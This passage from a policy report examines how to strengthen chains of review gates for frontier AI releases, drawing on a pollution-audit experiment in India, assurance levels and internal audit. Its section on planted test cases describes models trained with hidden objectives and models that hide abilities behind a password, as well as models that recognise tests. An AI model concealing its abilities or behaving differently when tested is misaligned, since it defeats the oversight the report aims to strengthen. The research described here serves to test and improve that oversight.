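To close gaps in coverage, a named person or body has to fill in a table for each release, with a column for each danger and a row for each gate. If a column is empty, the release waits until someone has tested for that danger. One specialist for each danger and one generalist for all of them would give every column two entries.

#### Shared errors and copied verdicts

Two reviewers may agree because they make the same mistake or because one copies the other. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) uses a model of human and AI reviewers to show that the public record can look identical in both cases. Blind review, in which reviewers can't see each other's verdicts, distinguishes the two. If the reviewers stop agreeing, they had been copying; if they still agree on wrong answers, they share an error and need different evidence.

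Wang's results come from simulations, and they show that learning how reviewers influence one another can reduce mistakes and still not be worth the resources it takes. For a handful of frontier releases a year, hiding the verdicts until everyone has submitted one would take so little effort that it could be done without studying that influence first.

Separate evidence costs more because each evaluator would write its own questions, run them on its own equipment, and work from raw logs instead of the developer's summary. All of them would still depend on the developer for access to the model, so some overlap would remain.

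#### Overrides and missed deadlines

A rejection should come with written reasons and stand unless a body with no stake in the release reverses it, also with written reasons. An executive could keep the power to delay a release, because holding back a system that the gates have approved cannot cause a dangerous one to be released.

If a review is late, the release should wait. This rule also delays safe systems, so it requires enough staff and a way to complain about delays.

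#### Approvals from other countries

Suppose countries A, B and C accept each other's approvals. A developer then needs only one of the three, and the rate in every country is 0.64. Now suppose that they first agree on a minimum standard as strict as C's. A developer still has three chances, so the rate is

1 − 0.90³ = 0.27.

If they also share a register and treat the first decision as binding on all three, it falls to 0.10. A common minimum standard therefore needs a rule against second attempts. Each approval should also list what the reviewers tested, so that no country mistakes a hacking test for a complete review.

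| Fault | Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Review shopping | Register, and reviewers the developer cannot choose | European device rules require disclosure; an experiment in India tested assignment |
| Gaps in coverage | A table of dangers for each release, with overlapping tests | Proposal |
| Shared errors | Separate evidence | Proposal, supported by theory |
| Copied verdicts | Blind review | Simulations |
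| Overrides and missed deadlines | Reasoned vetoes, refusal by default | Standard for approving new medicines, untested for AI |
| Weak foreign approvals | Common minimum standard and shared register | Aviation has common standards, which did not prevent the 737 MAX failure |

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to reform a market for auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that has required yearly audits of factories with high pollution potential since 1996. The factories chose and paid their auditors, and reported an average fee of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they hadn't taken.

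Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 2009 and 2010, a randomly chosen half of the plants followed new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
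2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

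The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

Under the old rules, the audits were nearly useless. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, while repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors also reported 73% of plants in the narrow band just below the limit, when only 19% were actually there. A narrow pass was presumably less likely to attract attention than a very clean result.

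Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. If auditors rarely failed a plant that was within the limit, their false-approval rate fell from roughly 65% to 14%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors.

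The factories under the new rules responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network that several of the researchers belong to, reports a 28% reduction. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

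Almost all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose, because the regulator rarely punished small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were less than 50% above it. Honest audits changed what factories did where the regulator was likely to act on them, so a reformed AI audit might produce more accurate reports without changing which systems are released if no one can veto a release based on its findings.

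The experiment tested the four rules together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on each other. A factory could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat checks, and even with those checks, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency unless they were assigned at random.

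Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. The regulator was convinced enough to adopt random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the factory nor an official can influence the choice. J-PAL gives no figures on false reports since then. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effect might fade, for example if the people repeating the checks began to collude with auditors.

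#### What may not carry over to AI

Nobody has a procedure for measuring whether a model could help start a pandemic that is as settled as the one laboratories use to check pollution in a water sample against a legal limit. If two honest evaluators disagreed, paying them for accuracy would reward the one who agreed with the checker, even when the checker was wrong.

The market for AI evaluation is also much smaller. Forty-two firms audited the Indian plants in the first year, and they were largely interchangeable. AI evaluators specialise, so a purely random draw might assign biologists to test a model's hacking skills. A fund would have to draw at random within each speciality, and some specialities may have only two or three credible organisations.

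An auditor also needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where getting to know a client is expensive. Developers will object to sharing their most valuable secrets with an evaluator they did not choose, so a fund would have to vet its evaluators' security before assigning them.

Repeat checks may be easier for AI than for factories in one respect. A stored copy of a model doesn't change, so a checker can run the same test on it a month later. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so even an honest auditor and an honest checker will get different readings.

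### Measuring a gate with planted test cases

Repeat checks compare one reviewer with another, so they miss errors that both make. A planted test case avoids this problem because whoever plants it knows the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical version by the economist David Rahman, in which a supervisor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it.

Airports routinely test their screeners with planted cases. Software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The GAO's fictitious medical device was also a planted case, but each board received only one, which is too few to estimate a board's error rate.

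To measure a gate's false-approval rate, a tester submits a number of systems known to be dangerous, mixed with ordinary ones, and counts how many the gate approves. Small samples leave a great deal of doubt. If a gate misses one case out of ten, its true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 45% (95% confidence interval). If it catches every case, the tester needs at least 29 of them to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, since

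0.90²⁹ = 0.047.

To show that the rate is below 1%, the tester would need 299 cases without a miss.

Sending the same cases through every gate would also show how often the gates fail together. Out of 200 dangerous systems, three independent gates with the invented rates would all approve about two. If they failed together on 30% of systems, they would all approve about seven. The test should also include safe decoys to measure false rejections, because otherwise a gate that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

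In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who weren't told the objective, to investigate the model. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, as most outside evaluators do, and failed. One model and four teams are too few to establish a success rate, but the result fits the view that limited access weakens a gate.

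A method that takes fewer resources is to hide a known ability in a model. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the question contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. An evaluator should be able to uncover the ability without knowing the password. A little further training on good answers often brought it out, so evaluators have a better chance of finding what a model can do if they are allowed to train it.

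Very few AI gates, if any, have a known false-approval rate. Training a deliberately dangerous frontier model to test a gate would be expensive and require strict security. Evaluators see only a few models a year, so 29 planted cases would far outnumber the real ones. Evaluators might also recognise a planted model, just as models increasingly recognise tests, and check it more carefully than usual. Even a good measurement would soon be outdated, because the next generation of models may hide its abilities in ways that the planted cases did not.

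Smaller test cases would avoid some of these obstacles. A tester could plant a doctored log, a test result that does not match the model, or a transcript in which an agent quietly breaks a rule. Each case would test one part of a gate. A reviewer who misses half of the doctored logs has a serious weakness, whatever the miss rate for whole models turns out to be.

### Levels of assurance

Even when error rates haven't been measured, auditors can at least state how thorough their audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can support, based on how long it lasts, what the auditors may see, and how far they have to trust the developer.

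| Level | Duration and access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through an interface, some internal information | Any deliberate concealment, abilities that are hard to bring out | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, records and staff | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
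| 3, high | Several years; full access and authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. At level 2, they rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one the public gets. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. They wrote in January 2026 that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, but hoped level 3 would be in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if investment began soon. Level 4 would suit an agreement between rival states, such as the United States and China, because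 it is meant to convince even a reader who assumes the company is cheating.

The scale would make review shopping easier to spot. Two favourable reports may look alike to an insurer or a foreign regulator, but a label would show that one auditor spent three weeks on an interface and the other spent six months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's certificate to lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially, so that a developer can't use an old approval for a new system.

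A level 2 audit should miss fewer dangers than a level 1 audit by the same people, but nobody has measured how many fewer, so an audit's level doesn't give its error rate. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and tracking how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. This would expose careless auditors but not an error that the whole profession shares, so an oversight body would also need planted cases.

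### Auditing the gates from inside the company

Outside evaluators mostly look at models, but a model can pass every test while the process around it fails. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI companies adopt internal audit from banks and listed companies. Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board, so the managers they examine do not control what the board hears.

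Audits would work at three levels. Model audits check dangerous abilities and safeguards. They give the most direct evidence, but they delay releases and their findings go out of date quickly. System audits check how the company protects its weights, monitors use and responds to incidents. Governance audits check release gates, the channels staff can use to raise an alarm, and controls on overrides. They are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid longest because a company changes its decision procedures less often than its models.

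For a chain of gates, the governance audit is probably the most useful part. An internal auditor could compare the list of released models with the list of completed reviews and report any model released without one. This check might have told OpenAI's board about the GPT-4 test in India much sooner. The auditor would not need a veto over releases, and would be more independent without one, since nobody can impartially audit a decision they helped make.

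Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixed team, in which a permanent chief auditor inside the company brings in outside specialists. Insiders can see secrets that the company would not show to strangers, while outsiders have less to fear from the chief executive. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that independence may be hard to preserve in a fast-moving company still run by its founders.

The European Code of Practice already calls for signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages its largest risks properly, but it doesn't specify whether that should be an internal audit team. Internal audit is long-established in other industries, but its use for catastrophic risks from AI is still a proposal. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that developers' current assurance covers more than technical questions.

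### A further reviewer when two disagree

Calling in a third reviewer only when the first two disagree saves work. *The hybrid confirmation tree* examines a version in which a person and an AI system judge a case independently. If they agree, their verdict stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

Researchers tested this rule on six existing sets of decisions, covering skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and whether released offenders would be arrested again. The rule was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among three people and needed 28–44% fewer human judgements. It worked best when the person and the AI system were about equally accurate and made different mistakes. None of the cases resembled a decision on whether to release a frontier model.

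Using such a rule for the final release decision could do harm. Suppose B and C review each system and A breaks ties. A release then needs two approvals out of three, so the false-approval rate is 0.15. If B and C both had to approve, it would be 0.02. A would mostly serve to overrule the stricter of the other two.

The rule is more promising inside a single gate. Suppose two independent reviewers, each as accurate as C is now, judge every system that reaches C, and a third settles disagreements. C's false-approval rate drops from 10% to 2.8% and its false-rejection rate from 20% to 10.4%. This takes about 2.3 reviews per system on average, compared with three if every reviewer judged every system. C can still block a release on its own, and it passes fewer mistakes to the rest of the chain. If the three reviewers always made the same errors, the extra reviews would not reduce either error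 rate.

### Delay, money and scarce evaluators

All these remedies take time. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart. Three consecutive reviews of 20 business days each would take about three-quarters of that time. Running them in parallel would reduce this to a quarter, or less if evaluators started on early versions and then checked what had changed. Sexton also proposes giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access to the model before its public release.

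A stronger objection is that evaluators are scarce, and adding gates does not create more of them. Suppose C's staff split into two teams, and each team, with half the people, misses 30% of dangerous systems. If their errors were independent, both would miss 9%, slightly better than C's 10%. If they always reached the same verdict on 30% of dangerous systems and erred independently on the rest, both would miss about 15%. In that case one strong gate is better than two weak ones, so an official who wants more layers should first ask where the staff would come from.

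The American testing centre in particular is short of money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* confirms an annual budget of $10 million, while Sexton puts it at $15 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, also uses $15 million and estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the White House's AI Action Plan. A House bill would provide $20 million. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because the exact need was still uncertain.

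As a rough estimate, if six developers each released a major model every 110 days, there would be about 20 releases a year. One level 2 audit of each, at $1 million, would cost $20 million a year, and three separate audits of each would cost $60 million. The present budget could not cover even one audit per release, but the common fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose could, at the contributions they suggest.

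Hiring would remain difficult. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the experts who can test these models could easily earn more in private companies, and suggested that they serve in government temporarily. Brundage and colleagues propose training academic researchers to take part in audits. Both measures would take time, so the first binding reviews should probably cover only the most capable models.

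### When the central regulator is the weak point

A government that replaced many uneven gates with one good regulator would create a new single point of failure. If C were that regulator and political pressure made it approve everything, the false-approval rate would rise from 0.10 to 1.

This is a practical concern in the United States. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days in April, and that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June. CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 days before the shutdown, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision. In November, AP said that CAISI's staff were reporting to the White House. A larger budget would improve the centre's tests but would not protect the results from political interference.

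A second evaluator under a different government gives some protection. According to Transformer, the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. The American centre may have found some that nobody published. Either way, the British findings reached the developers, and officials in Washington could not have suppressed them.

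A release should require the regulator's approval, but that approval should never be enough on its own, so that the other gates can still stop a dangerous system if the regulator gives way to pressure. Brundage and colleagues would apply a similar principle to the body that oversees auditors, by letting several governments appoint and remove its board members.

A central body can also weaken the chain by prescribing one set of tests. Every gate will then use the same tests, so a risky model that passes one gate will pass them all. The body would do better to prescribe results, such as the share of planted cases that a gate must catch, and let each evaluator decide how to catch them.
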